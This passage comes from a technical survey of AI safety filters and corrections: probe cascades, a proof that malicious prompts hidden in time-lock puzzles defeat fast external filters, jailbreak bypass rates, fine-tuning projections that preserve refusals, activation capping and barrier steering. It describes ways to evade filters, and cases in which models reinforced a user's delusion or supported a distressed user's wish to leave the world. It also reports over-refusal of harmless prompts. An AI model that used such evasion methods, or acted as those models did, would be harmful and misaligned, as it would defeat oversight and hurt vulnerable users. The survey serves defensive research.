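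Google DeepMind also uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and asks a language model to judge anything in between. The language model judged only about 8 per cent of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

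Probes the team trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Suppose a probe scores 50 harmful tokens at 1 each and the other 9,950 tokens in the prompt at 0. The average is only 0.005, so a probe that averages its scores may miss the harmful passage. One of the team's new designs uses the highest scores instead, which improved results on long prompts.

### A proof that filtering can be intractable

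Filters have to be fast and inexpensive to run, so they usually have much less computing power than the model they protect. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many jailbreaks to this gap. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some cases the gap makes filtering impossible.

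Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, predictable time to solve. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver has to square a number *r* *t* times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. Cryptographers believe nobody can speed this up much without knowing *p* and *q*, even with many computers working in parallel.

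The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Suppose *n* is 3 × 11 = 33, *r* is 2 and *t* is one million. The answer is the remainder when 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000 is divided by 33. The creator can replace the exponent 2^1,000,000 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20, which is 16. The answer is then the remainder when 2¹⁶ is divided by 33, which is 31. Anyone could solve this example because the squares soon repeat when the numbers are so small, but real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long.

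#### Filters on prompts

For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, Ball and colleagues construct a model and a source of malicious prompts that make the model produce harmful output. If the time-lock puzzles used in the construction are secure, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof hides an instruction in the random choices behind a text. If "hello" and "hi" are equally likely openings, one random bit decides between them, and a reader who knows the probabilities can recover the bit from the word. The malicious source replaces its random bits with a puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted using the puzzle's solution. These bits look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt looks like an innocent one. The model constructed in the proof recovers the bits, solves the puzzle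 and follows the instruction. On innocent prompts, it almost always behaves like an ordinary model.

Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their result in which the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the attacker uses the model's public key. These hold even for filters with more computing power than the model, but only if the model cooperates with attackers.

Another version covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, since rewriting is closer to projection. This version uses watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify a text as written by a particular model. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, a malicious prompt can survive a filter that makes only those edits.

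#### Filters on outputs

For any model whose outputs are varied enough, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can distinguish these outputs from the original model's, even if the filter has more computing time than the model.

The proof has to construct the measure of harm as well as the model, as the restatement in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes explicit. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and computing it may take far more time than the model or the filter has available. In the proof, computing the measure involves solving a puzzle hidden in the output, and the output counts as harmful if the solution reveals a harmful message. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise.

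An earlier version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filters outside the model can't make it safe, and that an aligned system's "intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment". The conference version drops that phrase from its title. It concludes that filtering requires about as much computing power as the model, along with access to its architecture and weights, and recommends that government auditors get such access.

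### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that some models defeat every fast external filter, but the 2025 version concedes that its constructed model may be contrived. Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They also argue that an outside body can't assume a model is well behaved, so it needs a filter that works whatever the model contains. This argument is strong for a regulator inspecting an untrusted model but weaker for a company that trains both the model and the filter, because the company needs a filter for only one model, which nobody built to solve hidden puzzles.

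The claim that a filter needs resources comparable to the model's also goes beyond what Ball and colleagues prove in their formal theorem on prompts. If the model can run for *t* steps, the theorem rules out filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and *t* were a trillion, the threshold would be roughly a million steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computing power.

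The model constructed in the proof follows a hidden instruction just as well as an open one, but jailbreaks can make a real model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy was 74 per cent with ordinary prompts but 32 and 49 per cent under two types of jailbreak. An attack can therefore get past a filter and still produce a poor answer. The difference between the two jailbreak results also suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

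Weak filters often fail. In a small experiment by Ball and colleagues, 34 per cent of 1,097 jailbreak prompts got past the prompt check of Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters, and 79 per cent got past the smaller ShieldGemma. Disguising the prompts in ways inspired by the theorem raised the figure for Llama Guard to between 66 and 88 per cent. These results support the warning about external filters that use little compute, but they don't show that every such filter would do as badly. The rates for Anthropic's systems can't be compared directly with these because the attacks were different and successes were counted differently.

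Probes avoid the main assumption of the theorem on prompts because they read the model's internals. If a model solves a puzzle and decrypts an instruction, the instruction has to be somewhere in its computation, and a probe can look for it there without solving the puzzle again. This agrees with Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filters need access to the model. But needing access doesn't mean that judgement has to be part of the model. Anthropic's developers train the probe separately, choose its threshold and can replace it without retraining Claude.

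A probe can read a model's internal representations and still misclassify them. Anthropic argues that attackers find these representations much harder to manipulate than the model's final output. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic, because their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

A probe also can't detect harm that the model doesn't represent. Ball and colleagues give the example of a plan to cut a company's costs that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. A probe might find signs of this in the model's activations if the model had worked out whom the plan would exclude. Otherwise, the harm might become apparent only after the company carried out the plan.

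## Can a model's weights or activations be kept in a safe region?

A probe reads a model's activations without changing them. Developers can also correct the activations directly, or restrict how training changes the weights that produce them. Both require finding the part of the model that matters for safety, but researchers disagree about whether such a separate part exists.

The methods for weights are meant to preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Companies often fine-tune models, and this can weaken the refusals even if the new data is harmless. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The share of malicious prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 2.4 to 8.8 per cent. When one training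 example in ten was harmful, the share rose to 56 per cent.

In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same problems without harmful examples and measured 52 per cent. Their model solved 71 per cent of the test problems, compared with about 25 per cent in the other experiment, so their training was probably more intensive. In both experiments the training objective scored only the maths, but the refusals depended on the same weights.

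### Updates with no effect on harmful prompts

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights *W*. Suppose a developer runs harmful prompts through the aligned model, records every input that one layer receives, and makes these inputs the columns of a matrix *X*. The layer's outputs are then *WX*. Fine-tuning adds an update Δ*W* to the weights, and the outputs become

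(*W* + Δ*W*)*X* = *WX* + Δ*W X*.

The outputs stay the same if Δ*W X* = 0, meaning every row of the update is at right angles to every recorded input. Training rarely produces such an update by itself, so the developer multiplies the update by a projector *P*, a matrix that removes the part of each row lying along the recorded inputs and keeps the rest. Since *PX* = 0, Δ*W P X* is also zero for any update Δ*W*. This is a projection in the strict sense, because Δ*W P* is the closest matrix to Δ*W* that meets the condition, measured by the sum of squared differences.

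For example, suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and weights (1, 1). Two harmful prompts give it the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2), so its outputs are 3 and 6. Without projection, fine-tuning on maths would add (1, 3) to the weights and change those outputs to 8 and 16. Both recorded inputs lie along the direction (2, 1), so the projector keeps only the part of the update along the perpendicular direction (1, −2). That part is (−1, 2), which makes the new weights (0, 3) and leaves the outputs for the harmful prompts at 3 and 6.

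The constraint also reduces the update's effect on maths problems. For a problem that gives the layer the input (1, 3), the output was 4 before training. The full update would have raised it to 14, but the projected update raises it only to 9.

To find *P* for a real layer, Peng and colleagues compute the matrix *XX*ᵀ and its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the recorded inputs along its direction, so the harmful prompts never use a direction whose eigenvalue is zero. Few directions in a real model are completely unused. In the example, a third harmful prompt with the input (1, 0) would leave no free direction, and the layer could not learn anything. Peng and colleagues therefore treat every direction whose eigenvalue is below a small threshold as free, which means the outputs on harmful prompts stay only approximately the same.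 This compromise is workable because inputs tend to be concentrated in a few directions. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of directions dominated the inputs that safety examples produced in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

### From one layer to the whole model

The developer records *X* before fine-tuning. If training then changes an earlier layer, the inputs to this one change too. Suppose the first harmful prompt now produces (2, 2) instead of (2, 1). The new weights (0, 3) give an output of 6 instead of 3, and even the original weights would give 4.

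Peng and colleagues separate the two causes. Leaving aside the layer's nonlinear step and a small term in which both changes multiply, the change in the output is

*W*Δ*x* + Δ*W x*,

where *x* is the original input and Δ*x* is its drift. The projector removes the second term but leaves the first. If every matrix in the network met the condition exactly, there would be no drift on the recorded prompts, because the first layer's outputs would stay the same, and so would the second layer's inputs, and so on. But Peng and colleagues project only one matrix in each block of the network, and the threshold makes even that approximate.

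New prompts also produce inputs that *X* doesn't contain. For an unrecorded harmful prompt with the input (2, 1.2), the projected update would change the output by 0.4 and the full update would change it by 5.6. The protection therefore extends to prompts that resemble the recorded ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a projector built from 120 harmful prompts left 24.8 per cent of answers harmful, and projectors built from more than about 220 left 4 to 6 per cent harmful.

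To limit the drift, Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a small number of active features, and penalise changes in the features that harmful prompts evoke. But when they increased the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the share of harmful answers rose from 35 to 68 per cent despite both protections. An exact constraint on every layer would hold for the recorded prompts after an update of any size, so this rise suggests that the remaining gaps matter more as the weights move further.

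### Projecting after training, during training, or by freezing

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product *BA* is the update to *W*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096 and the update has rank 8, they train about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, projects this update after training. Its subspace comes from the difference between the weights of the aligned model and those of the base model, the version before alignment training. Zhang and colleagues used Safe LoRA as a comparison. With 10 per cent harmful data, it reduced harmful answers from 56 to 36 per cent on the maths task. On a task of classifying film reviews, it reduced them from 48 to 11 per cent, but accuracy fell from 94.5 to 89.2 per cent. With clean maths data, it scored the same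 as unprotected fine-tuning.

If the developer applies the projector during training instead, later training steps can make up for what it removes from the update. In the two-dimensional example, the projected update (−1, 2) raised the maths output only to 9. Further training can double that update to (−2, 4), which raises the maths output to the intended 14 and still leaves the harmful outputs at 3 and 6.

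Zhang and colleagues' own method, GuardSpace, does this by building the projector into the network, so that each layer computes with *W* + *BAP* throughout training. It also splits the original weights into components, freezes those that contribute most to the response to harmful prompts, and trains only the others. In an experiment using maths data that included 10 per cent harmful examples, the projector alone left 5.2 per cent of answers harmful, freezing alone left 52 per cent, and the two together left 3.6 per cent. Freezing contributed more to accuracy, which was 28.0 per cent with both parts and 26.2 per cent with the projector alone.

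Peng and colleagues instead multiply each gradient, the direction of the next training step, by the projector. This works with ordinary gradient descent, but many optimisers rescale each coordinate separately after the projection, which can undo it. If such an optimiser changed (−1, 2) to (−1, 1), the product with the harmful input (2, 1) would be −1 instead of 0. GuardSpace avoids this problem because it applies its projector after the optimiser has changed the matrices.

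Kim and colleagues also use freezing, but they first change the coordinates used to describe the weights. In the example, freezing the first weight doesn't keep the outputs for harmful prompts fixed, because changing the second weight from 1 to 4 still raises the output for (2, 1) from 3 to 6. Suppose the developer instead describes the weights by one coefficient along (2, 1) and another along (1, −2). The first coefficient alone then determines the outputs for both harmful prompts, so freezing it keeps those outputs fixed and leaves the second free to change for maths. Their method, WSR-Tune, takes its coordinates from the inputs that harmful prompts produce. It then freezes the 10 per cent of coefficients to which the model's loss on safety examples is most sensitive.

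All four methods have results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same maths benchmark. The first two rows come from training data that was 10 per cent harmful, and the other two from clean data. The last row counts successful attacks, including jailbreaks, instead of harmful answers to plain requests, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Method | How it protects refusals | Harmful answers, unprotected → protected | Maths accuracy, unprotected → protected |
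|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Projects the finished update | 56.0% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 23.6% |
| GuardSpace | Projector inside the network, plus freezing | 56.0% → 3.6% | 23.8% → 28.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Projects each gradient, plus a penalty | 52.2% → 12.5% | 70.8% → 72.6% |
| WSR-Tune | Freezes coefficients in new coordinates | 20.8% → 6.9% | 41.2% → 39.0% |

The results suggest that developers can preserve refusals with little loss of performance on a narrow task, but they don't reliably show which method is best. Each team found that its own method outperformed the others, and rival methods' results varied widely between studies. One rival method, AsFT, penalises updates in directions that its designers consider harmful. It gave slightly higher maths accuracy than unprotected training in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but cut accuracy from 41 to 20 per cent in Kim and colleagues'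 tests.

The benefit also depends on how much safety the model would otherwise lose. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen-2.5-7B with an attack success rate of only 3.6 per cent, and WSR-Tune lowered it to 2.7 per cent. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate fell from 5.4 to 5.0 per cent.

All these methods preserve the aligned model's original responses to harmful prompts, so even a perfect projector would not fix a jailbreak that already worked. The person doing the fine-tuning also has to use the projector, so the methods suit a careful developer or a company that fine-tunes models for its customers. They offer no protection against someone who downloads a model's weights and wants to remove its refusals.

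### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Safe LoRA is based on the assumption that some directions in the weights are specific to safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this assumption in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the directions in which the two differed most as a candidate safety subspace. They repeated the tests on models trained only to give safe answers.

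Researchers first fine-tuned aligned models on either maths or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in a candidate safety subspace. A subspace specific to safety should have contained a larger share of the harmful update than of the maths update. This one contained about the same share of both, and no more than a random subspace of equal size. But its directions had unusually strong effects on behaviour. Compared with keeping random directions, keeping these improved maths more after maths training and increased harmfulness more after harmful training.

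Next they trained on a mixture that was 20 per cent harmful and tried to remove the harm by deleting the candidate directions from the update. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the full update raised maths accuracy from 74 to 81 per cent and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Deleting more of an update lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. Deleting the candidate directions reduced accuracy more sharply than deleting random ones, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

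Some other set of directions might still have been specific to safety, so a third experiment compared the updates with each other. The team took the main directions of each update and measured their overlap on a scale from 0 (perpendicular subspaces) to 1 (identical ones). Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space would score 0.1 on average. Alignment training and harmful training change safety in opposite ways, so any safety subspace should appear in both updates. All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the largest overlap was between the maths update and the harmful update. In the models trained only on safe answers, the largest was between the maths update and the safety update.

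The last experiment applied the same measure to activations, using 5,000 prompts from each of three sets, two of harmful prompts and one of maths problems. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths problems.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, and that projection-based defences are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. Their results are strong evidence against the candidate safety subspaces they tested, and so against the reasoning behind Safe LoRA. They are weaker evidence against GuardSpace, which doesn't need any direction to be specific to safety. It freezes everything a layer does along the directions that harmful prompts use, including what those directions contribute to other tasks.

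That approach still restricts what the model can learn about ordinary prompts, because they overlap with harmful ones. This should make the model worse at learning new tasks, but Zhang and colleagues found little sign that it did. A layer has thousands of directions, and a narrow task such as classifying news articles may need only a few of those that remain unrestricted. Training that teaches a model many new skills at once would be a harder test.

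Kim and colleagues accept that safety is spread across the original weights but argue that a change of coordinates makes it easier to protect. In their main comparison, the choice of which weights to freeze mattered more than the coordinates. Freezing the most safety-sensitive weights in the original coordinates reduced the attack success rate from 20.8 to 9.2 per cent, and the new coordinates reduced it further to 6.9, while accuracy fell from 40.4 to 39.0 per cent. The later methods can therefore preserve refusals during some kinds of fine-tuning, but none of them isolates a subspace that contains only safety.

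### Activation capping

A model's behaviour can also change during a conversation, while its weights stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues studied how models leave the helpful character that their developers trained. They had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each role under each of five different instructions. After using another model to discard answers that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which these averages differed most. In all three models, roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, close to the model's ordinary answers, and fantastical roles such as bard and ghost were at the other.

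The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for ordinary answers minus the average activation across roles. This axis closely matches the direction they had found earlier. In simulated conversations, the models' activations moved away from the Assistant end when the conversation resembled therapy or was about the nature of AI, but hardly moved when users asked for help with code. Moving away made harmful answers more likely but not inevitable. For example, the angel and demon roles were similarly far from the Assistant, but the demon role gave more harmful answers.

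Activation capping keeps a model from moving too far along this axis by adding max(0, τ − *h*·*v*) times *v* to each activation *h*, where *v* is the axis scaled to length one and τ is the floor. Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8), the floor is 2 and the activation is (1, 0.5). The component along *v* is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 1 below the floor, so the rule adds *v* once and gives (1.6, 1.3). The component along *v* is now 2, and the component at right angles to *v* is still 0.5.

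The researchers tried several floors and ranges of layers on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best floor was the 25th percentile of the values in their role-playing data, which was close to the average for ordinary answers. They had to cap several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 jailbreaks that asked the model to adopt a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

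These jailbreaks originally succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave roughly 26 to 35 per cent of them working. The researchers also chose the settings using the same kinds of test that they report, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

Longer conversations showed more directly what capping changes. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was developing a new kind of mind, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned worried relatives. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen responded more cautiously and didn't reinforce the delusion. In another, Llama supported a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

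The cap limits how far a model moves from the Assistant, but that distance is only a rough indicator of harm. The cap would pull the model back from an angel persona as readily as from a demon persona, and none of the four capability tests measured fiction or role-play. Unlike a least-restrictive shield, a floor near the average for ordinary activations must also change many of them slightly, especially in languages other than English, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*.

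### Learned limits on activations

One axis can't describe every kind of harm, so *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) defines the safe set with many limits. A small network converts each activation into a list of features *f*, and each limit has the form φ·*f* ≤ ξ, where φ is a list of weights and ξ is a threshold. Together the limits enclose a polytope, a region with flat faces. The training data labels texts only as safe or unsafe, but individual faces came to respond to different subjects, such as kidnapping or bullying.

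Before the model picks each token, software checks the activation against the limits. If the activation breaks a limit, the software searches for the closest activation that satisfies them all, and the model continues from there. This is only roughly a projection, because the search stops after a few steps and there may be no single closest permitted activation, since the limits apply to the features and not to the activation itself.

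Chen and colleagues tested the method against nine kinds of attack. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent for Llama2-7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 for Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 for Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. But under many attacks the corrected Ministral produced incoherent text, so not every failed attack ended in a sensible refusal. An ordinary neural network recognised unsafe activations better than the method did in all three models, but steering with it gave weaker protection.

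Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, replaced the flat faces with curved boundaries and adapted the control barrier functions that keep robots away from walls. A learned function *b* plays the part of the robot's distance to the wall, and the change in activation from one token to the next plays the part of its velocity, *u*. The method makes the smallest change to *u* that satisfies

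∇*b*·*u* + α*b* ≥ 0,

where ∇*b* is the direction in which *b* rises fastest. If *b* is −0.5, which marks the activation as unsafe, and α is 0.01, the correction has to raise *b* by about 0.005 per token. If α is 1, it has to remove the whole violation at once.

They also retested the polytope method and got worse results. It didn't reduce the average attack success rate for Llama2-7B, and reduced it only from 51 to 24 per cent for Ministral-8B. It gave almost no protection against an adaptive attack, which adjusts its prompts to the defended model. Their own method reduced Ministral's average rate to 0.8 per cent, and its success rate under the adaptive attack from 74 to 20 per cent. With their method, Gemma-2-9B's rate under the adaptive attack was still 53 per cent and varied widely between runs. Their method took 2.4 milliseconds per token to make a correction, compared with 191 for the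 polytope method.

Stronger correction blocked more attacks but made the model less useful. With Qwen2-1.5B, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 3 per cent. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 29 to 77 per cent and lowered the MMLU score from 56 to 38.

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction moves activations towards the learned safe set, assuming that simple equations describe how the model behaves from one token to the next. The proof does not show whether the resulting text is safe, which depends on whether the learned boundary matches what people mean by harm.

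### Removing concepts during training

Capping and steering have to remain in place for as long as people use the model. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, corrects activations only during training. The developer identifies a direction *r*, of length one, that represents an unwanted concept, and removes it from the activations at every training step:

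*h* ← *h* − (*h*·*r*) *r*.

If *r* is (1, 0), for instance, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer emails in which the polite replies also flatter the customer. The model could learn to be polite, to flatter or to do both, and the data doesn't show which the company wants. If the company removes a direction that represents flattery during training, the model can't use that direction to predict the replies, so training has to rely on other features. After training, the company stops removing the direction, and the model runs normally. The aim is to influence what the model learns from ambiguous data without changing the data.

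Permanently removing a direction can considerably damage a model's other abilities. When Tran and colleagues removed one from Gemma-2-9B while it was answering, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 70 to 32 per cent, but maths accuracy also fell from 74 to 50 per cent. Ablating a direction only during training avoids permanent removal, but the developer still has to find the right direction beforehand. If other directions also represent the concept, the model can learn it through them. Ponkshe and colleagues found overlap between harmful and ordinary prompts, which suggests that a narrow concept such as flattery is a more promising target than harm in general.

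## How much capability is lost?

Correcting a system can make it less useful in several ways. Suppose a delivery robot could cross a hospital lobby in 60 seconds by driving very close to patients, and the fastest safe route takes 80. The safety rule itself adds those 20 seconds, and better engineering can't remove them. The other losses depend on how the designer applies the rule. If the forbidden zone is wider than necessary, perhaps because a simple shape was easier to verify, the fastest permitted route may take 90 seconds. If the robot mistakes a potted plant for a patient, the time lost to this false positive depends on the fallback. Steering around the plant might take 1 second, while stopping and waiting might take 30. The checks also use computing power.

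Published figures often combine several of these losses and use different baselines. The wide forbidden zone makes the route 30 seconds longer than the fastest possible route, but only 10 seconds longer than the fastest safe one.

### When a shield costs nothing

Oh and colleagues prove that a shield need not reduce the agent's reward any further than the safety rule itself does. Their theorem compares two problems. In the first, the agent can choose only safe actions, meaning those whose every possible outcome lies in the largest controlled-invariant set. In the second, the agent can propose any action, but a least-restrictive shield replaces the unsafe ones, and the agent receives the reward for the action the shield executes. The best policy for the second problem, running behind the same shield, earns as much reward as the best policy for the first. If training ends a small amount short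 of the best policy, the shielded agent falls short of the best safe policy by at most that amount.

For example, suppose a state has four actions, A, B, C and D, and only A and B are safe. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, A leads to a total reward of 5 and B to 8. The shield replaces C and D with A, so proposing A, B, C or D is worth 5, 8, 5 or 5 respectively. The highest value is 8, the same as if the agent could choose only between A and B, because the shield leaves every safe action available and adds no new ones.

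The general proof applies this argument to the equation for *V*(*s*), the highest expected total reward that an agent can obtain from state *s*:

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*V*(*s*′)] }.

Here φ(*s*, *a*) is the action that the shield executes when the agent proposes *a*, *r* is the immediate reward, and *s*′ is the next state. E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. As *a* ranges over all possible proposals, φ(*s*, *a*) ranges over exactly the safe actions, so the equation is the same for both problems. It has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable rewards are the same.

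The proof doesn't require the shield to choose the nearest permitted action, or even a good one. In the example, the shield replaced C with the worse of the two safe actions, but this doesn't reduce what a trained agent can earn, because the agent can propose B itself. But the agent has to train with the shield in place. An agent that trained without it might have learned that C earns 10. If it kept proposing C after the shield was added, the shield would execute A, and the agent would earn 5 instead of 8.

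The theorem also relies on these assumptions:

- Every episode starts inside the largest controlled-invariant set.
- The environment and the rewards follow fixed rules, and the rewards can't be infinitely large.
- The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the system in that set, blocks every other action, and doesn't change over time.
- The learning algorithm would find the best policy in an ordinary problem of this type, which usually means that it has to try the available actions often enough.

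The assumption about the shield is the hardest to meet, because designers can rarely compute the largest set. By the same argument, an agent behind a stricter shield can reach the best policy that shield allows. In the lobby, that means 90 seconds instead of 80. The theorem also describes only the end of training, not how long training takes, and a shield can slow learning.

### Tests with approximate shields

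Oh and colleagues tested two approximate shields in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In both tasks, a small car had to stay inside a square wall. In the Goal task it drove to a target while avoiding four pillars, and in the Circle task it followed the edge of a circle as fast as it could.

Both shields used a learned safety value function and a learned fallback policy. The value-based shield relied on the function's estimate of whether an action was safe. The rollout-based shield simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and permitted the action only if the car could stop without hitting anything. A stationary car is safe in these tasks, so this check can catch mistakes in the learned function.

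Over five training runs per task, the rollout-based shield had no violations. The value-based shield had some, but fewer than either of two unshielded methods. One was SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with episodes that ended at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost of violations within a set limit.

On the Goal task, agents with either shield earned about as much reward as SAC, while CPO needed much longer training to catch up. On the Circle task, agents with the rollout-based shield earned clearly more than all the others. They also learned faster, probably because agents often hit the wall when they try to circle quickly, and the shield kept those crashes out of the training data.

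The results fit the theorem, but they don't show how much reward an unrestricted agent could earn. Both baselines were discouraged from violations, since SAC lost all further reward in an episode when the car crashed and CPO had a violation budget. In the Goal task, an unrestricted agent might earn only slightly more than a safe one, because the shortest route often misses the obstacles. In a task where the best route runs through a forbidden area, a shielded agent could match the best safe policy and still earn much less than an unrestricted one. These tasks were also easy to shield, because the car could always make itself safe by stopping and the researchers had a simulator to check each action.

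### The cost of a required format

For language models, requiring an output format helps separate the sources of capability loss. JSON can express any answer to a maths problem, so requiring it should not reduce capability. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that format requirements often do reduce performance. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models. The tasks were competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

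The team ran the same prompts with and without token masking to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Asking for a format lowered the open models' accuracy on the three reasoning tasks by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present without masking. Masking raised the share of answers in the correct format from 56 to 92 per cent, but the answers were no more accurate.

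This division of the loss depends partly on the order of the comparison. Lee and colleagues left out masking without any format instructions, because it made the models write incoherent text. The 1.6 points are therefore the loss from masking a model that has already been given format instructions. Without those instructions, masking would probably cause a much larger loss.

Masking can reduce a model's accuracy even when the model knows the format. When GPT-5.4 nano had to write XML under masking, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the space for the answer with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". It did not have this problem with JSON, and the older GPT-5 nano handled the same XML prompt well. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON.

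The loss from merely asking for a format seems to come from shortened reasoning. Structured answers were shorter than the same model's free answers 71 per cent of the time. Models were most likely to turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the answer became much shorter or much longer. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call improved accuracy significantly in 42 of the 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, though it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad first also helped, but it worsened accuracy in 11 comparisons.

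Asking for LaTeX also lowered writing quality scores by 5 to 16 points in the models tested without a scratchpad. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging changed the scores little, so the writing itself was worse. Reformatting in a second call recovered only part of this loss.

Three of the four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no capability on average when the prompt asked for a format but no masking was applied. Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss is a weakness of particular models, and that training might remove it.

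#### Spare capacity as a rival explanation

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that requiring a format lowers performance only slightly when a model has capacity to spare, but a lot when the task is already near the model's limit. On this view, the commercial models looked unaffected because the tests were too easy for them. Fan gave four commercial models hard competition maths problems and asked them to respond in a long JSON structure containing the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 per cent when it answered freely and 88.7 in the JSON structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent, and GPT-4o mini from 62.3 to 34.3.

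Fan also gave the models equally detailed instructions but let them answer in ordinary prose. Haiku then scored 80.7 per cent, so most of its loss came from the JSON structure rather than the length of the instructions.

Haiku lost nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues, and much of the difference between their result and Fan's comes from how the two experiments were set up. In Fan's test, 49 per cent of Haiku's JSON answers reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its accuracy back to 84.0 per cent. With a short JSON structure that had a single reasoning field, Haiku did slightly better than in free text. The formats Lee and colleagues used were similarly simple, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Truncation can't explain GPT-4o mini's result, because none of its answers reached the limit and raising it didn't help.

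The evidence about stronger models is more limited. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven fewer of 133 problems from the AIME maths competition when it had to use JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. It is also uncertain whether Sonnet is as unaffected as it appeared. It scored 93 per cent in a separate test of the same long structure, but 60 and 63 per cent in two later repeats. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers, because Sonnet's other results stayed stable.

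Fan didn't test grammar-based token masking, so the experiment doesn't contradict the estimate that masking reduces capability only slightly. It does weaken the claim that recent commercial models no longer lose capability when they have to follow a format. Both papers support letting the model reason freely and applying the constraint only to the final answer. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o mini's.

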